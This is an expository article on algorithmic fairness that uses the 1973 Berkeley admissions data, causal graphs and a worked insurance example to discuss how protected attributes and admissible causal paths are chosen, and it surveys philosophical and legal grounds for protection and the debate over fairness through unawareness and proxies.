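# Choosing Protected Attributes and Admissible Causal Paths in Algorithmic Fairness

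## What must be decided before an algorithm can be called fair

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of computer science and statistics that draws heavily on law and philosophy. It studies when computed decisions, such as those about loans, job interviews and release before trial, treat people fairly. Many definitions of fairness refer to a *protected attribute*, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which a decision should not depend, or should depend only in accepted ways. Anyone applying such a definition must first decide which characteristics deserve protection and which ways are acceptable. The second question is difficult because a person's sex, for example, can influence a decision by several routes at once, and people who agree that sex discrimination is wrong still disagree about which routes amount to it.

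Writers on the subject often explain the difficulty using the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, which involved no algorithm.

### The Berkeley figures

Berkeley received applications from 8,442 men and 4,321 women for graduate study starting in autumn 1973. It admitted about 44 per cent of the men and 35 per cent of the women, a gap far too large to be due to chance. An associate dean thought someone might sue, and the university asked the statistician Peter Bickel to look at the data. The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) points out that nobody sued, although textbooks often say someone did.

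Bickel published the results with Eugene Hammel and J. William O'Connell in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (*Science*, 1975). Because each department at Berkeley chose its own students, the three researchers looked for the bias department by department. Of 85 departments, four showed a significant bias against women and six against men. When the researchers pooled the departments and allowed for how hard each one was to enter, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

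The six largest departments show how this can happen.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments, and in the other two the men's rate was three or four percentage points higher. Yet across all six combined, the men's rate was fifteen points higher. The overall gap arose because men and women differed in where they applied. Departments A and B admitted more than 60 per cent of their applicants. Just over half of the men applied to one of those two departments, but only 7 per cent of the women did.

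In symbols, the overall rate for women is a weighted average of the departmental rates,

$$P(\text{admitted} \mid \text{woman}) = \sum_d P(\text{admitted} \mid \text{woman}, d)\, P(d \mid \text{woman}),$$

where $d$ runs over the departments and the weights $P(d \mid \text{woman})$ are the shares of women who applied to each. The men's rate has the same form with different weights. One can ask what happens when both sexes get the same weights. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching page drawn from a textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, does the sum with each department weighted by its total number of applicants. The men's rate comes to 39 per cent and the women's to 43.

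Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as a case where an association between two variables emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides the population into subpopulations. Such cases are mathematically consistent.

People can accept every number in the table and still disagree about which comparison bears on the charge of discrimination. As Navarro and Foxcroft put it in their textbook discussion of the case, "Statistics only solves part of the problem." Bickel and his co-authors thought that the admissions committees had behaved quite fairly on the whole, and that the trouble lay earlier, in an upbringing and schooling that steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Someone who thinks the choice of department is the applicant's own, or at least not the university's doing,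 will look at the departmental rows and see little or no discrimination against women. Someone who holds the university answerable for that choice, perhaps because some departments had a reputation for treating women badly, will look at the bottom row instead.

### The case as a causal graph

To say precisely what the two readers disagree about, researchers borrow a vocabulary from the study of cause and effect. A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each arrow standing for a direct causal influence. The simplest graph of the Berkeley case has three variables (sex, department and admission) and three arrows:

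- sex → department
- department → admission
- sex → admission

A *causal path* is a chain of arrows leading from the protected attribute to the decision. There are two here, one directly from sex to admission and one through department. Department is therefore a *mediator*, a variable on a path between the attribute and the decision. A *descendant* of sex is any variable that sex influences, directly or through other variables, so department and admission are both descendants.

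The *direct effect* of sex is its influence on admission that passes through no mediator in the graph. If a committee rejects a woman it would have accepted had she been a man applying to the same department, that is a direct effect. Whether an effect is direct therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes in the graph. Suppose referees write less enthusiastic letters for women, and the committee ignores sex but relies on the letters. In the three-variable graph of sex, department and admission, this influence is part of the arrow from sex to admission. If the modeller adds the letters to the graph, the same influence becomes an indirect effect through them.

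Dong, Cai and Zhao explain in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that Berkeley's university-wide admission rates estimate the total effect of sex on admission, along both paths together, while the rates within departments estimate the direct effect. They add that the direct effect reflects only bias in the admissions process itself, not structural sexism.

The departmental admission rates measure the direct effect of sex only under certain assumptions. One is that nothing unrecorded influences both the department a person applies to and the chance of getting in. Bickel and the statistician William Kruskal discussed a possible exception, the applicant's state of residence. If Californians tended to apply to certain departments and were also admitted more easily, the men and women applying to one department might differ in the proportion who were Californian, and comparing their admission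 rates would mix the effect of sex with that of residence. The published figures also don't include qualifications. If the few women who applied to engineering were stronger candidates than the men, equal admission rates would conceal discrimination.

A graph shows which variables influence which, without showing how. For that one needs *structural equations*, formulas that give a variable's value from its direct causes and from unobserved factors. Write $A$ for sex, $D$ for department and $Y$ for the admission decision. The Berkeley graph then corresponds to two equations:

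$$D = f_D(A, U_D), \qquad Y = f_Y(A, D, U_Y).$$

$U_D$ stands for everything else that affects the choice of department, such as an applicant's interests, and $U_Y$ for everything else that affects the decision, such as the strength of the application. If sex had no direct effect on admission, the second equation would not include $A$, and the graph would have no arrow from sex to admission.

The equations also give a meaning to *counterfactuals*, statements about what would have happened to a particular person had something been different. To find what would have happened if a woman rejected by the English department had been a man, we keep her unobserved factors the same, change $A$, and work through the equations again. The first equation might now give mechanical engineering, a department that admitted a larger share of its applicants, and the second might give an offer of a place. In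 that case her sex made a difference even if no committee paid attention to it. We can also change $A$ in the second equation alone and keep the department fixed at English, and she may well still be rejected. Both counterfactuals are valid, but the first lets sex act along every path and the second only along the direct one, so a definition of fairness must specify which counterfactual matters.

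### Three decisions

Suppose Berkeley hands its admissions to a program whose designers know both equations exactly, and so have complete causal knowledge of these three variables. They must still decide three things before they can call the program fair or unfair.

Anyone assessing whether an algorithm is fair must choose the protected attributes. Berkeley's officials broke their admissions figures down by sex. They could also have broken them down by age, or by the college where an applicant took a first degree, and might well have found gaps there too. People would disagree about whether a gap between graduates of famous and obscure colleges was troubling. A causal graph doesn't show which of these characteristics a decision-maker ought to disregard, because it represents each of them in the same way, as a variable with arrows running out of it.

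Designers must also choose a default for causal paths that nobody has yet argued for or against. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two. Under the skeptic viewpoint, every path from the protected attribute to the decision is a problem unless something justifies it. Under the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a worrying variable. Suppose an admissions program reads personal statements, and that men and women tend to write them differently. The path from sex through the statement to admission counts as discrimination under the skeptic default until someone defends it, but is acceptable under the benevolent default until someone objects. The choice of default would hardly matter if the designers had examined and labelled every variable, but real datasets can contain hundreds, and the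 default then determines how every undiscussed path is treated.

Finally, the modeller must choose the exceptions. Under the skeptic default, an exception is a *resolving variable*, one that sex influences in a way the modeller accepts as non-discriminatory. Under the benevolent default, it is a *proxy variable*, a descendant of sex that the modeller judges should not affect the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that only the modeller's choice of label distinguishes a proxy from any other descendant in the graph. Their example of a resolving variable is department choice. Treating it as one makes the path through department *admissible*, meaning that sex may affect the decision along that path without the decision counting as unfair. In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, Chiappa and Isaac (2019) add applicants' qualifications to a similar graph for a college.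 They call the direct path from sex to the decision certainly unfair, but allow that the path through department could be fair or unfair.

Whether the path from sex to admission through department is labeled fair or unfair changes what an admissions program must do, even though the records and equations stay the same. If all the paths from sex to admission are unfair, Chiappa and Isaac reason, then a prediction free of the unfair influence must be statistically independent of sex, a condition known as demographic parity. The program would have to admit men and women at the same rate. At the men's rate, Berkeley would have admitted roughly 400 more women in 1973. If the path through department is admissible, the program may leave the university-wide gap in place and need only treat men and women alike within each department.

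### Facts and evaluations

Two sentences about Berkeley will serve to mark a distinction that runs through the whole subject:

- Women applied more often to selective departments.
- Department choice is a fair ground for a difference in admission rates.

The first is a *factual* claim about how things were, and it can be checked by counting. Among applicants to the six largest departments, 93 per cent of the women and just under half of the men applied to the four that were harder to enter. If the counts had been different, the claim would have been false. The second is an *evaluative* claim about what ought to be done or what counts as a good reason. Someone who accepts all of these counts can still doubt it.

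Evidence can still bear on an evaluative claim. If a historian found that Berkeley's engineering departments had quietly told women not to apply, many people who had considered department choice a fair basis for the gap in admission rates would change their minds. They would do so because they also believe that a university should not benefit from discouraging women, which is itself an evaluative belief. Ordinary sentences often combine factual and evaluative claims. People who say "Berkeley discriminated against women" are usually both describing how admissions worked and condemning it, so two people can argue about the sentence without noticing that they agree on everything that happened. Evaluative claims are not just matters of taste, since people give reasons for them and some reasons are better than others.

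Data may be enough to decide which attributes to protect, how to treat an unexamined path and which paths to exempt, or these three decisions may rest on moral principles that no data could supply. In favour of data, researchers can measure whether a characteristic has any bearing on how well a student does, and what most people regard as a relevant reason. Against this, no measurement can show that something is fair or unfair until someone has said why it should count. Chiappa and Isaac write that labelling a path as fair or unfair takes "careful ethical and sociological considerations" and may not be possible from a dataset alone. This leaves open how much sociological considerations could settle without ethical ones.

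## How a characteristic comes to be protected

A formal definition of fairness represents the protected attributes by a letter, and the people applying the definition decide which attributes the letter stands for. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) use the letter $A$ and say that the decision whether to protect an attribute is "taken as a primitive in any given problem", whichever definition of fairness is used. A primitive is a term that a theory uses without defining it.

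Demographic parity, or equal rates of favourable decisions, shows what this means in practice. With $\hat{Y} = 1$ for a favourable decision, it requires that

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1).$$

Suppose a bank uses $A$ to record whether an applicant is a woman. The equation then fails whenever men and women have different approval rates. If $A$ instead records whether the applicant was born in an odd-numbered month, the equation fails whenever applicants born in odd and even months have different approval rates, and this failure is mathematically no less serious. The same substitution works in every other definition that contains $A$.

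Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, start from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. People have infinitely many qualities and no two people share them all, so someone has to decide which differences count for a given task. They argue that the users of a model must answer three normative questions: what makes two people equal for the task, which attributes to protect, and how treatment should vary with the qualities on which people are compared. They add that institutions already answer these questions when no algorithm is involved.

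Once an attribute is protected, somebody still has to choose which groups to compare, including combinations with other attributes. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of age. A developer might compare applicants under 30 with those over 60 and find no disparity, even though applicants aged 20 to 25 do much worse than those aged 60 to 65. A program can also treat men and women alike, and black and white applicants alike, yet treat black women much worse than white men. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

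### Protecting the causes of a protected attribute

Kusner and colleagues do suggest that the list should typically include the causes of any attribute on it. Their definition requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if the protected attribute, and everything it causes, had been different. A decision-maker can satisfy this by using only variables that the attribute doesn't influence, which include the attribute's own causes. For example, a lender that protects only applicants' own race could base loans on the race of their mothers and still satisfy the definition, because a child's race doesn't influence the mother's.

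This looks wrong, and Kusner and colleagues attribute the problem to the list of protected attributes. They argue that we should typically expect the protected set to be closed under ancestry, meaning that it includes whatever causes any of its members. For example, if race is on the list, mother's race should be too.

Protecting mother's race stops lenders from asking about it and can also restrict their use of other variables. Suppose employers discriminated against an applicant's mother because of her race, and the family has less money as a result. The causal graph then has an arrow from mother's race to family wealth, but none from the applicant's own race to family wealth. A lender who protects only the applicant's race may use family wealth freely. If mother's race is also protected, family wealth is a descendant of a protected attribute, and the lender can no longer use it freely.

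Later researchers have disagreed about how binding the suggestion is. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) treats closure as an explicit requirement, because otherwise one could discriminate on the causes of the protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) applies closure to religion, so that if a person's place of origin affects their religion, place of origin must be protected too. But *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), a defence of the 2017 definition, replies that closure "was never a fundamental property" of it. It says that the paragraph on closure grew out of a discussion with reviewers, and that its heading should have said only that the definition allows the use of ancestors. Deciding what to protect is a value judgement that should not be left to an automated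 procedure.

The reply seems right. The definition works for any list and produces no contradiction when the list omits an ancestor. The lender can learn from a causal graph that mother's race is an ancestor of race, but not that ancestors deserve protection.

Some causes of a protected characteristic plainly should not be protected themselves. Reckless driving causes disabling injuries, so a car insurer that protected disability and all its causal ancestors would have to protect reckless driving too. Mother's race is a persuasive example of an ancestor to protect because a lender has hardly any use for it except as a stand-in for the applicant's race. An insurer, however, has an obvious reason to use a driving record that is unrelated to disability. Protecting all causal ancestors therefore gives the right answer when we already think using the ancestor would be wrong, so the rule is a moral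 judgement about particular ancestors, expressed in causal terms.

The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson raised a puzzle about discrimination in general that suggests the same conclusion. *Discrimination*, an encyclopedia entry by Sangiuliano, illustrates it with a landlord who turns away a tenant because of the tenant's religion. The tenant has that religion because his parents taught it to him, and they learned it from his grandparents. The grandparents' teaching is a cause of the refusal, yet it would be strange to say that the landlord discriminated because of that teaching.

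Closure is also difficult for the modeller. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) notes that it requires measuring all the ancestors and including them in the model. The paper gives the example of redlining, where loan applicants' race may correlate with where they live. The modeller would have to know what produced that correlation before knowing what to protect. This difficulty rarely arises for sex, because datasets seldom record anything that causes a person's sex.

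### Rival grounds for protection

If the list of protected characteristics comes from outside the mathematics, there ought to be reasons for what is on it. Discrimination seems to include more than holding against people something irrelevant to the decision-maker's goal, though that simple account fits some cases. A restaurant owner who wants to make money, for example, has no reason to refuse a customer for being a Scorpio, or for being black. But when his customers are racists who would stay away if he hired black waiters, race is relevant to his profits, and refusing to hire black waiters still seems to be discrimination.

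Another proposal is to protect immutable traits, meaning those a person didn't choose and can't choose to be without. Race and age fit this definition well, but Sangiuliano points out that religion and marital status fit badly, since people can convert and divorce. The definition also covers too much, since nobody chooses to be tone-deaf, yet an orchestra may turn away a tone-deaf violinist.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen looks at society instead of the individual. He argues that the groups that matter are *socially salient*, meaning "important to the structure of social interactions across a wide range of social contexts" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Religion qualifies whether or not people choose it, but taste in music doesn't. The theory explains well why the Scorpio has less to complain about. She can eat at another restaurant, whereas someone rejected by one employer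 for her race is likely to face discrimination from other employers, landlords and the police as well, and the harms add up.

Sociologists could measure which characteristics are socially salient. They would surely find that education and income are among them, yet a hospital may require its surgeons to have medical degrees. Conversely, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, point out that an algorithm can sort people by web browser or apartment number. Neither is socially salient, but sorting by them could still be unfair, for example if it reinforces social inequality.

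Sex is salient for men as well as women, so a criterion of salience would protect both. Those who care mainly about histories of subordination would protect only the group that has suffered it. *The Fairness Field Guide* reflects this concern by using the term "marginalization attribute" where others say "protected attribute". A history of subordination explains why excluding women from a profession seems worse than excluding men. It does not so easily explain why many people would call it sex discrimination if a nursery refused to hire a man because he is a man. Sangiuliano adds that low intelligence is associated with deprivation, yet few people object when universities select for ability.

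Deborah Hellman thinks history matters because it affects what people's actions mean now. An employer who fires a woman for her sex demeans her, treating her as less than an equal, because employers have long used sex to demean women. Firing her for the number of syllables in her surname would be bizarre but wouldn't demean her. Hellman also thinks a person can demean only someone they have power over. Sophia Moreau objects that a male student who shuts a female classmate out of a study group because of her sex seems to demean her, even though he has no more power than she has.

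A boss might fire a woman out of sexism and convincingly blame her performance. If she never finds out and soon gets a better job, the firing sends no public message and does no lasting harm, but most people still feel that he wronged her. On Eidelson's theory, he did so by giving her interests less weight than they deserved because of her sex. The theory locates the wrong in how someone deliberates, which makes it less helpful for drawing up a list of protected characteristics, since people can discount each other's interests on account of any trait. A scoring program doesn't deliberate, so applying the theory to one would require examining the reasoning of the people who built or bought it.

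Moreau adds *deliberative freedom*, the freedom to decide where to work, whom to associate with or how to dress without always having to treat one of one's traits as a disadvantage. The idea fits religion well. A Sikh who must consider whether his turban will count against him every time he applies for a job has lost some of this freedom, even though he could take the turban off. People have no right to deliberative freedom where exercising it would unduly harm the interests of others. Critics reply that people have to think constantly about a trait only if many others hold it against them, in which case the real complaint is subordination. Moreau counts subordination as a separate wrong, along with being denied goods that one needs to take part in society as an equal.

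Five characteristics show how far these grounds come apart. The entries are rough, and people could dispute several of them.

| | Outside the person's control? | Socially salient? | History of subordination? | Costly to live with when others hold it against you? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Largely | Yes | Yes, for women | Yes |
| Age | Yes | Yes | Uneven | Sometimes |
| Religion | Partly | Yes | Depends on the religion and country | Yes |
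| Obesity | Disputed | Probably | Stigma more than formal exclusion | Yes |
| Postcode | Partly | Seldom by itself | Mainly through race or class | Sometimes |

Age and sex have similar entries in the first two columns, but everyone who lives long enough passes through the same ages. A rule that charges young drivers more can therefore treat people alike over their whole lives, unlike a rule that charges one race more.

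If protection depends on lack of control, medical research on how far people can control their weight bears directly on whether obesity should be protected. The same research hardly matters if protection depends on what employers express about fat people by refusing to hire them as receptionists. Each ground makes the question of what to protect partly factual, but different facts matter for each, and those facts don't settle which ground to adopt.

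Philosophers choose between the grounds largely by testing them against intuitions about cases. Immutability would exclude religion, for example, so they give up immutability and keep religion on the list, because they are surer of some entries than of any theory that would explain them. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, doubts that any single explanation will work. He finds that accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations can each explain some standard cases of direct discrimination, but all explain algorithmic discrimination less well.

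### Lists in law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects a closed list of nine characteristics: race, sex, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, age, disability, religion or belief, marriage or civil partnership, and pregnancy or maternity. To bring a discrimination claim under the Act, someone who loses a job because of their weight, or is refused a loan because of their address, must show that the case concerns one of the nine. The meaning of the listed terms can still be disputed. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that "sex" in the Act means biological sex.

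The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, property, birth and a dozen or so others, so its list is open. But the Charter addresses EU institutions and member states, and doesn't directly bind private firms. Firms are subject to directives, which Regoli and colleagues set out by ground and field. The directive on race and ethnic origin covers employment, healthcare, education, and goods and services, while the one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work. Under these directives, a bank's duty not to discriminate by age therefore covers hiring but not lending. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by age.

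Cases at the edge of a listed ground have had mixed results. In 2014, in the case of Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU employment law contains no general ban on discrimination for obesity, although obesity can amount to a disability if it hinders someone's work in the long term. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), as European Futures' *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* recounts, the Court refused to treat an applicant's country of birth as a proxy for his ethnicity. Ancestral closure, which extends protection to the causes of a protected attribute, might have supported his claim.

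Place of residence has gained more protection in lending. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, forbids discrimination against legal residents on the basis of nationality, place of residence or any ground listed in the Charter. Lawyers may still have to argue about whether "place of residence" covers a postcode or only a country.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, leaves more to judges. Article 14 prohibits discrimination in people's enjoyment of the other Convention rights, and its list of grounds ends with "or other status". In *Carson v United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a pensioner's country of residence could be such a status, although the pensioners lost for other reasons. Judges can use an open list to address forms of unfairness that nobody foresaw in 1950, but a developer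 can't know in advance everything the list covers.

Section 15 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms names several grounds, including race, religion, sex and age, and courts may add analogous ones. The Supreme Court of Canada added sexual orientation in *Egan* (1995). In *Corbiere* (1999) it explained that analogous grounds rest on characteristics that a person can't change, or can change only at "unacceptable cost to personal identity". This addresses the main weakness of the immutability theory, which is that people can change some protected characteristics, such as religion. A believer could convert, but the state has no legitimate reason to ask her to. Courts must still judge what is "unacceptable", and they can't do so by measurement alone.

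### When a protected attribute predicts well

Insurers have long charged men and women different prices because their average life expectancies and accident rates differ. In 2004 the EU passed a directive on equal treatment in goods and services, which barred insurers from using sex to set different premiums or benefits for individuals in new contracts from December 2007. Member states could opt out where relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data showed that sex was "a determining factor", in the words of *CJEU*, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' summary of a later case.

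Belgium used the exception for life insurance. Two individuals and the consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the law, and the Belgian constitutional court referred the matter to the Court of Justice. *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (Kokott, 2010) framed the question as whether taking the insured person's sex into account was compatible with fundamental rights.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2011) declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explained how the rule against different premiums and benefits applied after the judgment. The rule remains in force.

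The exception let insurers use sex only where accurate data showed that it predicted risk. The Court struck down that use without requiring proof that the actuaries were wrong, so a characteristic's predictive value is not enough to remove its protection.

The Court objected that an exception with no time limit worked against the directive's stated aim of treating men and women equally. It didn't hold that using an accurate predictor is always unfair. EU law still allows insurers to charge by age, which, like sex, predicts death and isn't chosen. Insurance law treats sex and age differently because of a political decision about sex, which the Court then required the legislature to carry out fully.

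### Replacing attributes with social determinants

Tang, London and colleagues (2026) think the argument over which personal characteristics to list starts in the wrong place. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, a position paper first posted in 2025, they propose that auditors look at people's surroundings. They define a *social determinant* as a variable that describes a context, such as a neighbourhood or institution, and has the same value for everyone in it. Social forces such as investment or policy must substantially shape how the variable differs from place to place. If it is an average over people, the group's boundaries must be drawn without reference to the characteristics being averaged. School funding per pupil in a postal area meets these conditions.

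A postcode is only an administrative label. Tang and colleagues point out that nobody can improve the label, but a government can give the area's schools more money or clean up its air. People usually ask whether a postcode stands in for race. Tang and colleagues ask what is wrong with the place, which also matters to its white residents.

They back the proposal with data showing how much people with the same protected attributes can differ. In 2023 census data for California, African American women in the least deprived areas had a median income of $38,000, compared with $18,800 in the most deprived. In an American healthcare system with one screening guideline for all its regions, the median age at which white women had their first breast cancer screening differed by nearly five years between rich and poor areas. An audit by race and sex alone would miss both gaps. The figures don't show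 how much of either gap the areas caused, because poorer people also move to poorer areas.

Tang and colleagues model admissions to a selective college with applicants from a rich region and a poor one. The college reserves places for minority applicants, who are concentrated in the poor region. Majority applicants from the poor region went to the same bad schools but get no reserved places, so they must compete with richer applicants for the places that remain. The model implies that this harm becomes harder to avoid as the gap between the regions narrows and as the quota grows. For this result, Tang and colleagues assume that race makes no difference to academic preparation within a region. They acknowledge that this leaves out discrimination inside schools, which is one of the main reasons people give for racial quotas.

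Tang and colleagues reject treating neighbourhood deprivation as another protected attribute or as a mediator between race and the outcome. Estimating how a person's outcome would change if their race were different doesn't show how it would change if their school had more money. Pollution and poor transport also harm people of every race, so they needn't lie on a causal path that starts from race.

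A list is still needed, because somebody must choose the determinants. The number of golf courses in a district satisfies all three conditions about as well as school funding does. An auditor who measures school funding and ignores golf courses is relying on a view about what people need and what society owes them. Existing measures of disadvantage also reflect different views of this kind. The Area Deprivation Index ranks neighbourhoods by socio-economic disadvantage, the Index of Concentration at the Extremes measures how far privilege and deprivation are polarised, and the Child Opportunity Index measures conditions that matter for children's development. A neighbourhood with cheap housing and excellent schools might count as deprived on the Area Deprivation Index and fortunate on the Child Opportunity Index, and a lender or hospital can't tell from the definition of a social determinant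 which index to use.

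## Leaving the attribute out: fairness through unawareness

The simplest way to stop a program from deciding by race or sex is to leave race and sex out of its inputs. Kusner and colleagues include this among their definitions of fairness under the name *fairness through unawareness*: an algorithm is fair so long as it makes no explicit use of a protected attribute. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, write the rule as an equation,

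$$F(X, A) = F(X),$$

where $A$ is the protected attribute, $X$ is everything else in a person's record and $F$ is the decision. Two people with the same $X$ must get the same decision, whatever their $A$.

Anyone who adopts this equation takes a position on causal paths, even though it contains none. Suppose Berkeley's admissions program isn't given applicants' sex. The direct arrow from sex to admission disappears, but sex can still affect the decision through the choice of department, the wording of a personal statement or any other descendant of sex in $X$. Because leaving the attribute out is enough to make a program fair under this definition, the definition treats direct use of sex as wrong and every indirect path as admissible. For example, a program that rejected everyone who had taken maternity leave would still count as fair.

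Many people who favour blind decisions claim only that a fair program must not use sex directly. They consider unawareness necessary for fairness but not sufficient, so somebody still has to judge the indirect paths.

### The red car

Leaving an attribute out can also create a disparity that using it would remove. Kusner and colleagues show this with an insurer predicting drivers' accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer can observe race and car color, but not aggressiveness.

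Let $A$ be 1 for members of that race, who make up half of all drivers, and 0 for everyone else. Let $U$ be aggressiveness, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let it be independent of race. $X$ measures a driver's taste for red cars and $Y$ the accident rate relative to the average:

$$X = A + U, \qquad Y = U.$$

An insurer that follows the rule of unawareness fits a line predicting $Y$ from $X$ alone. Since $A$ has a variance of 0.25, the slope is

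$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.8,$$

and the prediction is $0.8X - 0.4$. Consider a driver of average aggressiveness, so that $U = 0$. If $A = 0$, the insurer predicts −0.4, and if $A = 1$, it predicts 0.4. The driver's true accident rate is 0 either way. Changing race while holding aggressiveness fixed has moved the prediction by 0.8, although the insurer never knew anyone's race.

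If the insurer uses race as well, the best-fitting prediction is $X - A$, which equals $U$. Subtracting $A$ removes the part of the taste for red cars that comes from race and leaves the part that comes from aggressiveness. The prediction no longer changes when race does, and its average squared error falls from 0.2 to 0.

A defender of unawareness can still object that using race leads the insurer to quote different prices to people whose records differ only by race. Suppose two drivers, one from each race, have the same taste for red cars, $X = 1$. The blind insurer predicts 0.4 for both, while the insurer that uses race predicts 0 for one and 1 for the other. The critic replies that the driver with the prediction of 1 is more aggressive. Both want to treat like cases alike, but they disagree about whether likeness depends on the drivers' records or on how they drive.

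The correction works only if the causal graph is right. Race must not affect accidents by any route, the taste for red cars must not itself cause accidents, and aggressiveness must be independent of race. Race must also affect the taste for red cars linearly, as the straight-line fit assumes. Kusner and colleagues describe two situations where using the attribute fails to remove its influence. In one, a city predicts arrests from where people live. Segregation ties race to neighbourhood, and heavier policing of a neighbourhood itself produces more arrests. In the other, a university predicts its students' later success, which gender discrimination directly affects.

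To include a direct effect of this kind, let $Y = U + \eta A$, where $\eta$ is the size of the effect. When the attribute changes, the best prediction from $X$ and $A$ moves by $\eta$, while the prediction from $X$ alone moves by $0.8 + 0.2\eta$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the prediction that uses the attribute moves by 0.5 and the blind one by 0.9. With $\eta = 2$, they move by 2 and 1.2. Leaving the attribute out therefore reduces its influence, but doesn't remove it, when past discrimination has strongly affected the outcome that the program learns to predict.

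Kusner and colleagues found something similar in a survey of 21,790 American law students. They predicted first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades, with and without race and sex. Leaving out race and sex raised the typical error only slightly, from 0.873 to 0.894. They then used a causal model to simulate how the predictions would change if students' race were different. Both sets of predictions shifted, but those made without race and sex shifted less. The simulation assumed that the causal model was correct, so it can't show how either method would treat real students. A designer needs to know which variables affect which before deciding whether to use the attribute, but unawareness appeals partly to people who doubt that anyone knows this.

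### Reasons for blindness

Legal scholars use the term *anti-classification* for the view that it is wrong to sort people by race or sex, whatever the purpose. Unawareness applies this view to algorithms. Schwöbel and Remmers class it as a procedural criterion because it concerns how someone makes a decision, not who gets the jobs or loans. A lender who follows it can honestly tell a rejected applicant that changing only the race entry in their record would not have changed the decision.

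The rule is also easy to check. Tschantz (2022) notes in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that an inspector can look at which data a firm collects and uses. The inspector needs no causal graph or theory of why groups differ, and the firm can't disguise a racial penalty as a correction.

Tschantz reports Alexander and Cole's reasons for treating the direct path more strictly than an indirect one with the same effect. They think the law forbids even accurate generalisations by race partly to catch inaccurate ones, and partly because the open use of race reinforces hostile attitudes. A program that uses a correlate of race nobody has noticed doesn't reinforce those attitudes in the same way. Alexander and Cole therefore hesitate to condemn such use while it stays hidden, though they expect someone to discover it eventually. But the people denied loans are just as badly off whichever variable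 the lender used.

### Proxies

The usual objection to unawareness is that other variables, such as postcodes, can stand in for the missing one. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Adult dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to test fairness methods. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder. Virtually everyone listed as a husband is male and virtually everyone listed as a wife is female, so deleting the sex column does little to hide the sex of married people.

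Less obvious combinations of variables can do the same, and machine learning is good at finding them. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, reports a consensus that blinding a model to race or sex doesn't by itself prevent discriminatory effects. It adds that discarding information about race makes bias harder to detect. A more recent survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), also concludes that blinding isn't enough to prevent discriminatory effects. The point about detection is strictly an objection to auditing without race data. The equation $F(X, A) = F(X)$ limits what the program may use, and a firm can satisfy it while keeping race in a separate file to check the results.

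Defenders of unawareness have a better reply: many features correlated with a protected attribute are good reasons for a decision. Schwöbel and Remmers give the example of a job that requires an engineering degree. In many countries more men than women hold one, so the requirement lowers the share of women hired, yet an employer who needs an engineer may surely ask for the degree. *Race-Aware Algorithms* concedes that removing everything correlated with race might leave no meaningful model, because race influences so much of American life. Critics who object to proxies therefore need to explain which correlated features are wrongful to use.

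Tschantz searched the literature for a definition of proxy discrimination and found several. He identifies seven elements that different writers combine in different ways. Applying the definitions to the blind insurer shows how much they can differ.

| Element | Question | Taste for red cars |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Can someone infer race from the feature? | Partly; the correlation is about 0.45 |
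| Proxy use | Does the feature influence the prediction? | Yes |
| Target unused | Does the model leave race itself out? | Yes |
| Bottom-line impact | Do predictions differ by race? | Yes, by 0.8 on average |
| Consequential use | Does using the feature produce that difference? | Yes |
| Capacity-induced use | Does the model use the feature because it indicates race? | No, because it indicates aggressiveness |
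| Substitution | Does the model use the feature because race is missing? | No |

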